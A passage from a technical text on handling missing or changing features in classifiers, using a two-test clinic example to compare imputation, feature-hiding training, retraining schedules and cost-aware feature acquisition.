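where x is a patient's list of recorded features, y is the outcome and the multiplication by q is done feature by feature.

Both corrections assume that every feature goes missing at a constant rate, independently of the patient and of the other features, and that patients and outcomes haven't changed. Zhou and colleagues first tested them on artificial data that met these assumptions. One of the two features was missing 90 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent at deployment, and these rates were reversed for the other. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the outcome's variance, so always guessing the mean outcome scores 1.

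| Model | Two identical features | Confounded features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, old weights | 1.259 | 1.103 |
| Linear, corrected weights | 0.186 | 0.209 |
| Linear, trained on new data with outcomes | 0.178 | 0.206 |
| XGBoost, uncorrected | 0.166 | 0.475 |

The corrected linear model did almost as well as one trained on new outcomes. XGBoost needed no correction when the features were identical, because it could use whichever copy was present. The noise level stated in the paper is too high for errors this small, so the simulations must have used less noise, but the ranking of the methods is clear. With real features and invented linear outcomes, correction helped less. On a banking dataset, it reduced the linear model's error from 0.480 to 0.442, compared with 0.433 for a model trained on new outcomes.

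The correction made predictions worse on real hospital data. Zhou and colleagues predicted death within 48 hours at two hospitals with 3,006 and 2,663 patients, training at one and testing at the other. In one direction, the linear correction lowered the AUC from 0.593 to 0.540 and raised the mean squared error from 0.143 to 0.439. In the other, it lowered the AUC from 0.576 to 0.556 and raised the error from 0.122 to 0.373. The hospitals probably differed in their patients as well as their records, and doctors may have ordered tests according to each patient's condition. The correction attributes every difference in the data to record-keeping, so it suits a sudden clerical change at one institution, such as a new question on the intake form, much better than a move between hospitals.

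### Whether to use the pattern

Where gaps are visible, a team has to decide what its scores should mean. Catoire and colleagues distinguish two targets:

- Pattern-conditional: P(Y | observed values, pattern of gaps)
- Unconditional: P(Y | observed values)

These are the two risk columns in the hospital's table. The pattern-conditional risk uses more information, so at the hospital it can only improve the best achievable predictions. It is also easier to learn, because the hospital knows which values are missing for each past patient. It can count how many patients with a positive A and no B were sick, whatever the reason B was missing.

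Calculating the unconditional risk requires an assumption about patients whose values are missing. The risk for everyone who is positive on both tests has to include people who would have been positive on B but never had it. In the running example, the hospital can estimate this risk because the decision to order B depends only on the diagnosis, which is in the training records. Among patients who had B, 162 of the 180 sick ones (90 per cent) and 24 of the 240 healthy ones (10 per cent) were positive, and the same rates apply to patients who didn't have B. The hospital then combines these rates with A's error rates and the overall prevalence to get the unconditional risks. If doctors had also based the decision on a symptom that made a positive B more likely, the rates among tested patients would have been misleading.

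The choice of method often determines which risk is estimated, without anyone noticing. Separate models for each pattern, missingness indicators, and constant imputation followed by a flexible model all estimate the pattern-conditional risk. Averaging over missing values and multiple imputation without indicators estimate the unconditional risk. Even "a model for patients without B" is ambiguous. A model that uses only A gives patients with a positive A a score of 0.50 if it is trained on all 1,000 patients, but 0.125 if it is trained only on the 580 who lacked B.

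#### The trade-off

Catoire and colleagues, citing *A cautionary note on the use of the missing indicator method* (van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons, 2020), argue that a shift in why values go missing can distort the pattern of missing values enough to cancel the gain from using it, whereas a correct unconditional prediction stays the same. They leave the choice between the two to a judgement of how likely a shift is. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues, 2022) used simulations to compare methods for clinical models and showed that a team should handle missing values during development in a way that fits how the clinic will handle them in use.

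If doctors at the hospital ordered B almost at random, an indicator would make little difference before or after the breakdown. The more closely their orders follow the disease, the more the indicator helps at the hospital and the more it misleads after the breakdown. Consistent with this, Rockenschaub and colleagues found in experiments that after non-ignorable shifts, ignoring the pattern of missing values helped most when that pattern had been highly informative. Neither using nor ignoring the pattern recovered the best possible predictions.

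Even without a shift, a classifier that ignores the pattern of missing values can give scores that are right on average but wrong for every group. At the hospital, patients with a positive A and no B would get a score of 0.50, although only one in eight is sick. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, by You, Ou and Shi, reports a similar effect with conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible outcomes meant to contain the true one a stated share of the time. On data from many hospitals, the standard method met its 90 per cent target overall but reached only 82 per cent among patients with few missing values.

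There is little evidence from real patients on the size of the trade-off. Catoire and colleagues compared three methods on 678 accident victims in Bordeaux, 147 of whom had severe injuries. Separate models for each pattern of missing values had a Brier score of 0.165 (lower is better), multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with indicators 0.299. Giving every patient the average risk of 21.7 per cent would have scored about 0.170, so the separate models did only slightly better than that and both imputation methods did worse. For the 424 patients with complete data, multiple imputation still scored 0.229 against 0.129 for the separate model. These patients had no values to fill in at prediction time, so something other than the choice of target must have hurt the imputation methods. Catoire and colleagues suspect that the version with indicators needed interactions between the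 indicators and the other features. They did not test what happens after a shift.

#### Testing a model's reliance on gaps

A team can find out how much a shift would hurt before it occurs by training under one measurement policy and testing under another, as *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) uses such a test for graph neural networks, which make predictions from networks of linked cases. It trains models on data where half the values are missing for reasons that depend on the data, then tests them on data with 0, 25 and 50 per cent of values missing at random.

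The hospital could run a masking test on the 420 patients who have had B. With their B results visible, the total error cost is 82 for the model with the indicator and 96 for the model without it. Hiding B for all of them raises these costs to 720 and 192. These patients are sicker than average, so the costs of a real breakdown would differ, but the result is a clear warning that the model with the indicator could do much worse in one.

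### Imputation trained for the prediction task

Standard imputation fills gaps with estimates of the missing values, while task-aware imputation fills them with values chosen to help the classifier. In *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026) tested whether the task-aware approach makes predictions more robust when values go missing differently in training and testing.

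The method starts with whichever standard imputation gives the best validation accuracy. It then trains the classifier together with a network that adjusts the filled-in values, so that both reduce the classification error. Penalties discourage large adjustments and poor reconstruction of the data. The trained network can fill in values for new cases in a single step.

Salvador and colleagues artificially removed values from 36 complete datasets. In one set of experiments, the rate of missing values differed between training and testing. In another, the reason values were missing differed. They compared the method with filling in means or medians, copying values from similar cases, and two more elaborate imputation programs. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the method and whichever alternative did best on the test data. This is a demanding standard because nobody could know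 in advance which alternative would do best.

| Training gaps | Test gaps | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% missing | 30% missing | −1.5 | 25% |
| 10% missing | 50% missing | +12.4 | 74% |
| 10% missing | 70% missing | +8.7 | 67% |
| 30% missing | 10% missing | −1.5 | 26% |
| 30% missing | 50% missing | +14.3 | 82% |
| 30% missing | 70% missing | +10.6 | 82% |
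| completely at random | at random | −1.3 | 24% |
| completely at random | not at random | +17.8 | 80% |
| at random | completely at random | −2.5 | 24% |
| at random | not at random | +15.4 | 78% |
| not at random | completely at random | +13.5 | 80% |
| not at random | at random | −2.7 | 23% |

When the rates differed, the method kept 82 per cent of the accuracy achieved with complete data, compared with 70 per cent for the best standard method. When the reasons differed, the figures were 84 and 72 per cent. These averages combine large gains in some conditions with small losses in others.

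Salvador and colleagues attribute the gains to the size of the increase in missing values. The rate in the test data seems to matter at least as much. The method lost accuracy when the rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent but gained the most when it rose from 30 to 50 per cent, an equal increase. It gained whenever at least half the test values were missing.

The results are harder to explain when values go missing for different reasons than in training. Training on values missing not at random led to a large gain when values were later missing completely at random, but training on values missing at random led to a loss in the same setting. The researchers suggest that models trained on values missing at random come to rely on a structure that disappears when the gaps are completely random. They did not test this explanation, and the method doesn't model why values are missing.

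The method's advantage almost disappeared when the training and test data had the same kind and rate of missing values. Across 98 datasets of this sort, it kept 89.3 per cent of complete-data accuracy, while filling in the mean kept 89.0 per cent. More accurate reconstruction of the missing values was only weakly related to better classification, with rank correlations of 0.16 and 0.32 for two versions of the method. A clinic that expects a few more missing values than before therefore has little reason to adopt task-aware imputation. A clinic that expects to lose half its values has a better reason to try it, preferably in comparison with a simple model trained without the features most likely to disappear, which the study did not include.

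## Training for missing features in advance, and when to retrain

A clinic that expects to lose test B can prepare by changing how it trains its classifier. It has to do this before it loses the test, while it still has complete records.

### Hiding features at random

The simplest preparation is to hide features during training. Each time the learning algorithm uses a past patient's record, the software replaces the values of a new random selection of features with a "missing" marker but keeps the diagnosis. At deployment, the software hides nothing and uses the same marker for values that are actually missing.

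If the clinic's software hides B half the time during training, a flexible model learns the four risks for patients with both tests. It also learns that patients with a positive A and no B have a risk of 0.50, so one model can replace several reduced-feature models. Because the software hides B regardless of patients' health, a model trained this way on complete records can't pick up doctors' ordering habits.

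Hiding features also changes how simpler models distribute their weight. Suppose two laboratories run the same test, which is always right. A linear model predicts the outcome as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the results and the outcome are +1 for sick and −1 for healthy. With complete records, weights of 1 and 0 are perfect, but the prediction drops to 0 if the first laboratory fails. If the software sets each result to 0 with probability q during training, the expected squared error becomes

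[(1 − q)(w₁ + w₂) − 1]² + q(1 − q)(w₁² + w₂²).

For any given total weight, the second term is smallest when the two weights are equal. At q = 0.5, the best weights are 2/3 each. Either laboratory's result alone then gives a prediction of 0.67, which has the right sign, but both results together give 1.33 instead of 1.

In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014), van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues derive the general version of this formula, which averages over all possible deletions without creating any altered records. When half the pixels were deleted at random from test images of handwritten digits, training this way cut the error rate by 40 to 60 per cent, depending on the loss function. They tuned the training on images with the same share of pixels missing as the test images, so a clinic would need some idea of what share of its features will be missing.

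Hiding features during training can even improve predictions on complete data, because it makes a model less likely to fit chance patterns. On Amazon product reviews, it cut errors by up to 22 per cent. Hiding 80 to 90 per cent of the features worked best for the reviews, and errors rose sharply at higher rates. For DNA sequences, the best rates were between 15 and 40 per cent. The reviews had 20,000 word features, few of them relevant. A clinic with a handful of informative tests has much less redundancy, so it should start with a lower rate.

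#### A genomic test with 175 features missing

In *SHIFT*, Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026) tested random hiding on a severe real mismatch. Their model predicts how long cancer patients will survive, so it is not a classifier. It is a transformer, a type of neural network, and it leaves missing features out of its calculations instead of filling them in. In each round of training, they hid a random number of each patient's features, up to half.

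The researchers trained the model on 470 lung cancer patients with 197 genomic features, then applied it to 102 patients at a US site that had measured only 22 of those features. The table gives the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order (0.5 for guessing).

| Model | Missing features | C-index at the US site |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, trained with hiding | left out | 0.570 |
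| SHIFT, trained without hiding | left out | 0.555 |
| Cox regression | filled with means | 0.570 |
| Cox regression | filled from similar patients | 0.496 |
| XGBoost | handled by the program | 0.520 |
| Best other model trained on the 22 shared features | none | 0.528 |

All these scores are modest, and SHIFT only tied with Cox regression, a standard survival model from 1972, used with mean imputation (filling in each missing value with that feature's average). The scores come from combining five versions of each model. When the researchers instead scored each version separately and averaged the results, SHIFT got 0.537 and three older methods with mean imputation got 0.545 to 0.558. With 102 patients, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

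The study is more informative about how hiding features affects performance when none are missing. On brain tumour data with complete records, hiding lowered the C-index on validation patients from 0.549 to 0.533, but raised it at two outside sites, from 0.548 to 0.583 and from 0.501 to 0.567. Hiding too many features was harmful. When the software could hide any number of them, the C-index on complete lung cancer data from an outside site fell from 0.597 to 0.544.

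Yavuz and colleagues hid features at random, but a sequencing panel always omits the same genes. A team that knows which features a site lacks should hide exactly those features in some training examples.

### Preparing for the worst deletion

Hiding features at random prepares a model for the average case, whereas Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, prepare it for the worst case. They imagine an adversary who sees each training case and its true class, then zeroes up to K features to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible. They train the classifier to minimize its loss against this adversary.

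Their starting point is the support vector machine, a classifier that penalizes cases on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. With the class y coded as +1 or −1, the usual loss for a case is

max(0, 1 − y × w·x).

Each feature j contributes y × wⱼ × xⱼ towards the correct answer. The adversary removes the K largest contributions, so the loss becomes

max(0, 1 − y × w·x + sum of the K largest contributions).

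A model that relies on a few large weights does badly under this loss. The problem remains convex, so a standard solver can find the best weights. But the number of variables grows with the number of cases times the number of features, which in 2006 limited the method to about a thousand cases and a thousand features.

In the main experiment, Globerson and Roweis trained classifiers to tell apart 12 pairs of similar handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit. They then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. Error rates rose less for the worst-case method than for an ordinary support vector machine. The best K was well below the number of pixels deleted. It was about 25 for telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels deleted. Random deletions mostly remove pixels that matter little, so training for 50 worst-case deletions would be excessive.

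Such caution can make ignoring both tests the clinic's best defence. Suppose both kinds of error count equally and an adversary can remove one result per patient, choosing the correct one whenever the tests disagree. Following the remaining result then leads to 280 mistakes per 1,000 patients, while ignoring both tests and treating nobody leads to 200. But if half the patients lose A and the other half lose B by chance, the clinic can reduce this to 150 by treating only those with a positive B.

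In later experiments, training for average rather than worst-case deletions also worked better when features were deleted at random. With one of their loss functions, van der Maaten and colleagues did better than the worst-case method at every deletion level on the digits. However, the methods they compared used different loss functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for average deletions. *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (2014) avoids this problem by applying random deletion to a support vector machine, and its method also beat the worst-case method when more than 10 per cent of features were missing.

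Worst-case training makes more sense when somebody chooses which features to remove. Spammers, for example, drop the words that filters look for, which is one of the cases Globerson and Roweis had in mind. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) studies people who leave out some of their features to get a favourable decision, as an applicant might omit a poor test score. Even then, modelling who gains from withholding which features is less pessimistic than assuming an adversary who can harm every case.

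### Avoiding values that are often missing

A model can also learn not to need the values that tend to be absent. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, define a model's missingness reliance, ρ, as the share of cases for which it needs at least one missing value. Training then minimizes

expected prediction loss + α × ρ,

where a larger α makes the model avoid gaps more strongly.

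For a linear model, the method puts a heavier penalty on the weights of features that are often missing, which removes those features from the model. A decision tree can be more selective, because it uses a feature only for patients who reach a split on that feature. At each split, the method adds a penalty for patients who would reach it without a value for the feature.

Suppose nurses order test B only after a positive result on test A. A tree that splits on B first needs a missing value for 680 of 1,000 patients, but one that splits on A first, and on B only when A is positive, never does. In a similar example from Stempfle and colleagues, on cognitive impairment, an ordinary tree starts with a brain scan that 77 per cent of patients never had. Their tree uses the scan only after a poor score on a cognitive test, and its AUC is 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary tree.

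The table compares XGBoost with their version of boosted trees on four datasets.

| Prediction | AUC, XGBoost | Reliance, XGBoost | AUC, avoiding model | Reliance, avoiding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| change in dementia diagnosis | 0.790 | 61% | 0.785 | 2% |
| credit risk | 0.784 | 69% | 0.756 | 6% |
| life expectancy of countries | 0.982 | 56% | 0.959 | 17% |
| high blood pressure | 0.848 | 96% | 0.832 | 0.3% |

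The losses in AUC are small partly because the researchers considered only settings that kept at least 95 per cent of the best AUC, then chose those with the lowest reliance. A clinic should base that limit on error costs, since a drop of 0.03 in AUC may or may not change any treatments.

Avoiding missing values depends on the gaps following a pattern. If B is missing for a random 30 per cent of patients, any model that uses B for everyone has a reliance of at least 30 per cent, which can be lowered only by using B less. If the gaps carry information, a model with missingness indicators may predict better. If nurses stop ordering B after a positive A, the value needed for the tree's second question will be missing. Stempfle and colleagues suggest, as future work, stopping at the missing value and returning the prediction at that point in the tree. In the clinic this would give a score of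 0.50, which is correct if the breakdown has nothing to do with patients' health.

#### Missingness as a branch

A tree can instead treat "missing" as a value. When the program considers a split on B, it tries sending patients without B down each branch. It also tries splitting patients with a recorded B from those without, and keeps whichever option works best. Kapelner and Bleich had already added this rule to BART, a method that sums many small trees, and studied its use for predicting numbers. In *An Efficient and Effective Model to Handle Missing Data in Classification*, Mehrabani-Zeinabad, Doostfatemeh and Ayatollahi (2020) tested their model on yes-or-no classification with ten public datasets. Its accuracy was close to that of two tree methods with careful imputation. On the largest dataset, it ran in less than a minute, while the imputation took more than four hours.

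The model cannot classify a case with missing features if its training data was complete. Hiding values at random in that data would create gaps to train on, and unlike the gaps in a hospital's records, these would not depend on doctors' judgements.

### Features that only guide training

Sometimes a team knows from the start that a feature will be missing when the classifier is used. An online shop, for example, knows which past visitors clicked on a product, but has to predict purchases before anyone clicks. In 2009 Vapnik and Vashist proposed using such features, which they called privileged information, only during training. Their original method used the extra features to estimate how hard each training case was, so that training would not force the model to fit cases that were too hard.

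*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) connected the idea to distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions. A clinic that will lose B would proceed as follows:

1. Train a "teacher" on A and B.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for the training patients, usually after moving them towards the middle.
3. Train a "student" that uses only A to match a mixture of the real diagnoses and the teacher's probabilities.

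For patients with a positive A, the student learns the average of the teacher's scores, 0.50. Counting diagnoses would give the same number, so the benefit of using a teacher isn't obvious here. The teacher does help if many past patients have no diagnosis on file, because it can score them too.

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, found little support for the method. One of the 2015 experiments had 50 ordinary features and a privileged one that gave each case's exact distance from the true boundary. With 200 training cases, distillation raised accuracy from 0.87 to 0.95. With 1,000 cases the ordinary model reached 0.94, and with 2,000 it matched the distilled model. In other published experiments, the advantage disappeared when Provodin and colleagues trained the ordinary model for longer or replaced the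 privileged features with a constant. On four real datasets, from fields including online retail, healthcare and aeronautics, the methods did no better than a model without privileged information.

Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, did find that descriptions, tags and object locations that came with training images could improve image classification. Together, the studies suggest that privileged features are worth trying when labelled cases are scarce and the features are unusually informative. A fair test would give the ordinary model the same design and training time, and include a run with the privileged features replaced by noise.

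### When to retrain

If preparation was inadequate or never happened, the clinic may need a new model. Retraining is worthwhile when

(cost per case with the adapted old model − cost per case with the new model) × number of cases

exceeds the cost of new data, diagnoses, training and validation. The number of cases is how many the new model will handle before it too goes out of date.

A retrained model has to be compared with the old model after adaptation. Suppose the maker of test B changes the formula and the test's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A miss still costs 4 and a false alarm 1. At its old threshold, the old model now costs 480 per 1,000 patients. Retraining would reduce that to 304, but so would lowering the old model's threshold below 0.10, so that the clinic treats everyone with at least one positive test. The clinic needs some recent diagnoses to find that threshold, but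 probably fewer than it would need to train and validate a new model.

Changes in error costs alone don't call for retraining if the scores are accurate and the model isn't too simple. Neither does a pure prior shift, or a feature that is missing now and then. Three other changes make a stronger case:

- **A feature gone for good.** The clinic can train a reduced-feature model from old records, without new diagnoses, though it still has to validate it. If averaging over B already gives accurate scores, as it does in the running example, even this saves nothing.
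- **A new feature.** The old model has no place for it. Suppose the clinic gains a test C that is as accurate as B and independent of both other tests given disease. The best model with all three tests costs about 74 per 1,000 patients instead of 160. If retraining costs 1,500, it pays for itself after about 17,400 patients, leaving aside the price of the test. Because of the independence, the clinic could also multiply the old odds by 9 after a positive C and divide them by 9 after a negative one. Real tests often overlap, and then it has to retrain.
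- **A changed relation between features and outcome.** The clinic needs a new model once the old scores no longer put patients in a useful order.

#### Timing repeated retraining

When data keep drifting, the clinic faces the decision again every few months. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, choose the schedule that minimizes

α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period,

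where α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in one period wrong.

They also prove a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. If there are T periods, and models from consecutive periods never differ by more than L in error rate on the same data, the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With ten periods, L = 0.01 and α = 1, the limit is zero, so the team should keep its old model. The limit is loose. In this example a single retraining could save at most 0.3, so it would not be worthwhile at α = 0.5 either, although the formula allows up to two.

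The usual alternative is a drift alarm, which triggers retraining whenever the data change significantly, regardless of what retraining costs. Regol and colleagues instead use a simple regression to forecast the error rates of current and future models from those of past models. They retrain if doing so lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost, set so that the actual cost should stay below it 95 per cent of the time.

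The table shows average results for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall. The ideal schedule uses perfect knowledge of future error rates.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm (ADWIN, 5% level) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Forecasting method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Ideal schedule | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

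The alarm triggered too few retrainings when the cost of retraining was low and too many when it was high. Over a range of retraining costs, the forecasting method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, although some of the margins were tiny. An earlier cost-aware method did slightly better on the seventh, a dataset of flight delays.

The forecasts need data and trained models from earlier periods. The main experiments used eight such periods, which a clinic with its first classifier won't have. The method also chooses only between keeping the current model and replacing it. Regol and colleagues mention work by Hoffman and others from 2025 that adds fine-tuning as a third option. A clinic could similarly add the option of keeping its old model with an updated threshold and forecast the cost of doing so, which would often lead it to retrain later.

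## Deciding which features to pay for

In most of the cases so far, a feature was either available or missing, but a clinic can often pay to get a missing result. Turney pointed out that you can't tell whether a test is worth its price unless you know what errors cost. *Test cost and misclassification cost trade-off using reframing* (Maguedong-Djoumessi and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) builds a method on his point. It is rational to buy every test that seems to have some predictive value if errors cost far more than tests, and to buy none if they cost far less. Between these extremes, the clinic has to calculate which tests are worth buying.

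### What one more test is worth

The value of a test for a patient is

expected error cost of the best decision now − average expected error cost of the best decision once the result is known.

The clinic should buy the test if this value exceeds the price. Suppose every patient already has a result for A, and prices are in units of one false alarm. Half of the 320 patients with a positive A are sick, so at equal error costs the clinic's best decision without B costs 0.50 per patient. With B, the clinic treats only those who test positive on B, which results in 16 false alarms and 16 misses, or 0.10 per patient. B is worth the difference, 0.40 per patient with a positive A. After a negative A, B is worth nothing, because even a positive B raises the risk only to 0.36, and the clinic still would not treat the patient.

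| Cost of a miss | Value of B after a positive A | Value of B after a negative A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.74 |

When a miss costs 19, the threshold is 0.05. The clinic then treats everyone with a positive A regardless of B, and uses B only to find patients with a negative A who can safely go untreated. If a miss cost more than 144, the clinic would treat everybody and neither test would be useful. So Turney's rule holds when both error costs rise together, but raising only the cost of a miss changes which patients B is useful for and eventually makes B useless.

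Now suppose B costs 0.20 and a miss costs 4. Per 1,000 patients, the total cost is 320 without B, 360 with B for everyone and 304 with B only after a positive A, so ordering B selectively is cheapest. A clinic that had to order the same tests for all its patients would skip B at this price, because it would pay at most 0.16 for it.

Selective ordering also gives test A a use that the masking test didn't show, since hiding A alone did no harm there. If A isn't on file yet, the clinic can buy it first and use the result to decide who needs B. This costs 304 plus the price of A, compared with 360 for skipping A and giving everyone B, so A is worth up to 0.056 per patient.

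### Hiding features in a finished model

Maguedong-Djoumessi and Hernández-Orallo start from a classifier that somebody has already trained, and ask which features to supply to it. They define joint cost as a weighted sum,

joint cost = α × error cost + (1 − α) × feature cost,

where α is between 0 and 1. If both costs are in the same units, α = 0.5 ranks the options by their plain total.

Their example is a flower whose four measurements cost 3, 2, 10 and 5. One model uses two measurements that together cost 13 and makes a mistake that costs 15, for a total of 28. Another uses only 5 worth of measurements but makes a mistake that costs 20, for a total of 25. A third uses all four and gets the species right, so its total of 20 is the lowest. If it would still be right without the measurement that costs 5, hiding that measurement would reduce the total to 15.

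The method has three steps:

1. Train a model once, on all the features.
2. On validation data, hide every possible subset of features from the finished model and record the error cost and feature cost of each.
3. At deployment, pick the subset with the lowest expected joint cost under current prices and error costs, and buy only those features.

Prices can differ between patients, for example because of insurance, and step 3 can account for this. To hide a feature, the clinic can mark its value as missing. Maguedong Djoumessi did this in Weka, a machine-learning program, by replacing whole columns with question marks. Alternatively, the clinic can run the model with each possible value of the feature and use the most frequent prediction. If every value gives the same prediction, the clinic has no reason to buy the feature for that patient. The researchers considered this second method more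 powerful but used the missing marker, which required no changes to the models.

Hiding features usually lowered accuracy, though on a diabetes dataset some models were most accurate with several features hidden. In one test on that dataset, a miss cost 200, while a false alarm and the glucose measurement cost 50 each. The cheapest option for a support vector machine was to buy no measurements.

#### JROC plots

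Maguedong-Djoumessi and Hernández-Orallo compare subsets and models on what they call a JROC plot, with feature cost on the horizontal axis and error cost on the vertical axis. Each point is a combination of model and subset, and points nearer the bottom left are better. If A costs 0.05, B costs 0.20 and a miss costs 4, the clinic has these four points.

| Tests bought | Feature cost | Error cost | Total |
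|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Two points have the same joint cost when α times the difference in error cost cancels (1 − α) times the difference in feature cost. They therefore lie on a line with slope

−(1 − α) / α.

At α = 0.5 the slope is −1. The clinic slides a line with this slope outwards from the bottom left corner, and the first point the line touches is the best choice. As on an ROC graph, only corners of the convex hull can be best. The clinic should buy nothing when α is below 0.09, A when it is between 0.09 and 0.48, and B when it is higher. Buying both for everyone is never best, because B alone gives the same error cost for less money.

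#### Searching fewer subsets

Testing every subset soon becomes impractical, since 16 features already have 65,536. A backward search tests far fewer. It starts with all the features, tries hiding each one, keeps the best result, tries hiding each remaining feature, and continues until none is left. This takes

m(m + 1)/2 + 1

tests for m features, or 137 for 16. The researchers tried three definitions of "best": lowest error cost, lowest feature cost and lowest joint cost. As a baseline, they tested the same number of subsets chosen at random.

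The experiments used six small public datasets with 4 to 11 features and 150 to 768 cases. The researchers tested four kinds of model (a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier, and boosted and bagged trees). They trained the models on a third of each dataset, compared feature subsets on another third, and kept the rest for testing. They used five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and repeated everything four times. In the uniform context, all features had the same price and all errors had the same cost. In the varied context, they multiplied each price and error cost by a random factor between about 1/150 and 150, then rescaled the totals. The table gives mean joint costs, which are comparable only within a column.

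| Search | Uniform context | Varied context |
|---|---|---|
| every subset | 0.240 | 0.0200 |
| backward, by error cost | 0.258 | 0.0247 |
| backward, by feature cost | 0.255 | 0.0241 |
| backward, by joint cost | 0.258 | 0.0266 |
| random subsets | 0.291 | 0.0300 |

In the uniform context, the feature subsets chosen by the backward searches cost 7 to 8 per cent more than those chosen by a full search. In the varied context they cost 20 to 33 per cent more, but still beat random subsets on average.

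Much of the backward searches' advantage over random subsets may arise because they always consider buying no features, an option that random sampling easily misses. This would explain why the search guided by feature cost did as well as the others even when every feature had the same price, which left it no basis for choosing which feature to hide next. The option to buy nothing matters most at α = 0.1, where features are expensive relative to errors, and about 60 per cent of the advantage in the uniform context came from this setting.

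Maguedong-Djoumessi and Hernández-Orallo report that in the varied context the search guided by feature cost was significantly better than the other two backward searches. This appears to be a mistake, because they required a difference in average rank of only 0.30, whereas the standard formula gives about 1.11 for five methods and 30 comparisons. The actual differences, 0.75 and 0.87, exceed the first threshold but not the second.

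The reported costs may also be too low. The full search had the lowest mean cost, or tied for it, in all 60 combinations of dataset, α and context. On separate test data, another search should occasionally have done better by chance. The researchers explain that no search can beat one that covers every subset, but this is guaranteed only on the data used to choose the subset. The figures are therefore better evidence of how closely the quick searches match the full one than of what new cases would cost.

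The study has no retrained baseline either. Reduced-feature models did best in Saar-Tsechansky and Provost's experiments, so a fair test would include a model trained on each subset of features. With at most 11 features, this would have required no more than 2,048 small models per method and dataset.

If the classifier isn't retrained, the results depend on how the software handles missing values. If it treats a missing B as "negative", as in the masking test, A looks worthless on the JROC plot, although the fault is in the software. A clinic using such a plot should try more than one way of filling in unbought features before deciding that a test isn't worth its price.

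The method also chooses the subset before any results are known, so it cannot order B only if A is positive. The researchers left case-by-case selection of features for future work.

### Buying features one at a time

If A costs 0.05 and B costs 0.20, buying A for everyone and B only when A is positive has a feature cost of 0.114 and an error cost of 0.24. The total of 0.354 is lower than for any fixed subset of features. Researchers call this active feature acquisition, in which a policy determines from the results so far which feature to buy next, or whether to stop and classify.

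#### Cost-sensitive trees

A decision tree tests features in sequence, so it is a natural way to represent such a policy. A cost-sensitive tree adds a feature only if the expected saving from fewer errors exceeds the feature's price. The clinic's tree would start with A, then move to B if A is positive and stop if A is negative. Maguedong Djoumessi notes that some researchers who study these trees regard missing values as useful, since a value may be missing because it was not worth buying, in which case filling it in would serve no purpose.

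*A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) distinguishes these trees from methods that plan with a learned probability model, methods that learn a policy from simulated acquisitions, and hybrids of the two. All four share the problem that a feature may be worth acquiring mainly because of the later acquisitions it leads to.

#### One-step rules

The simplest planning method buys the feature with the largest immediate benefit, then repeats the calculation. In the clinic, the error cost before any test is 0.80. Feature A reduces it by 0.48 for a price of 0.05, a net gain of 0.43. Feature B reduces it by 0.64 for a price of 0.20, a net gain of 0.44. Maximizing immediate net gain therefore means buying B, after which A is useless, for a total cost of 0.36. The best policy buys A first because A can make B unnecessary, a saving that the one-step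 calculation ignores. Dividing benefit by price happens to give the right order here, with a ratio of 9.6 for A and 3.2 for B.

Many one-step rules ignore error costs and buy the feature that most reduces entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the class, sometimes dividing the reduction by the feature's price. B reduces entropy by 0.53 bits after a positive A and by 0.13 bits after a negative A. But when a miss costs 19, B is worth nothing after a positive A and 0.74 after a negative A, so a rule based on entropy would send the wrong patients for the test.

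The objective in *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) has a similar problem. It rewards confidence in the most likely class and subtracts a fixed penalty λ for each feature bought. After a negative A, buying B leaves the average confidence unchanged at 0.94, so this objective would never lead to buying B. The paper suggests a low λ and a large budget for medicine, where the stakes are high, but neither setting makes a miss count for more than a false alarm.

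One-step rules can also overlook features that are informative only in combination. To address this, Huang, Dinh and Oliva (2025), in *Information Templates*, learn a small library of feature sets that are informative together and use it to guide each purchase. They report better results than existing methods, with lower feature costs and less computation.

#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the highest total reward, can in principle find policies that look ahead. *Classification with Costly Features in Hierarchical Deep Sets* (2019) states the goal as minimizing the average of

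classification loss + λ × price of the features bought.

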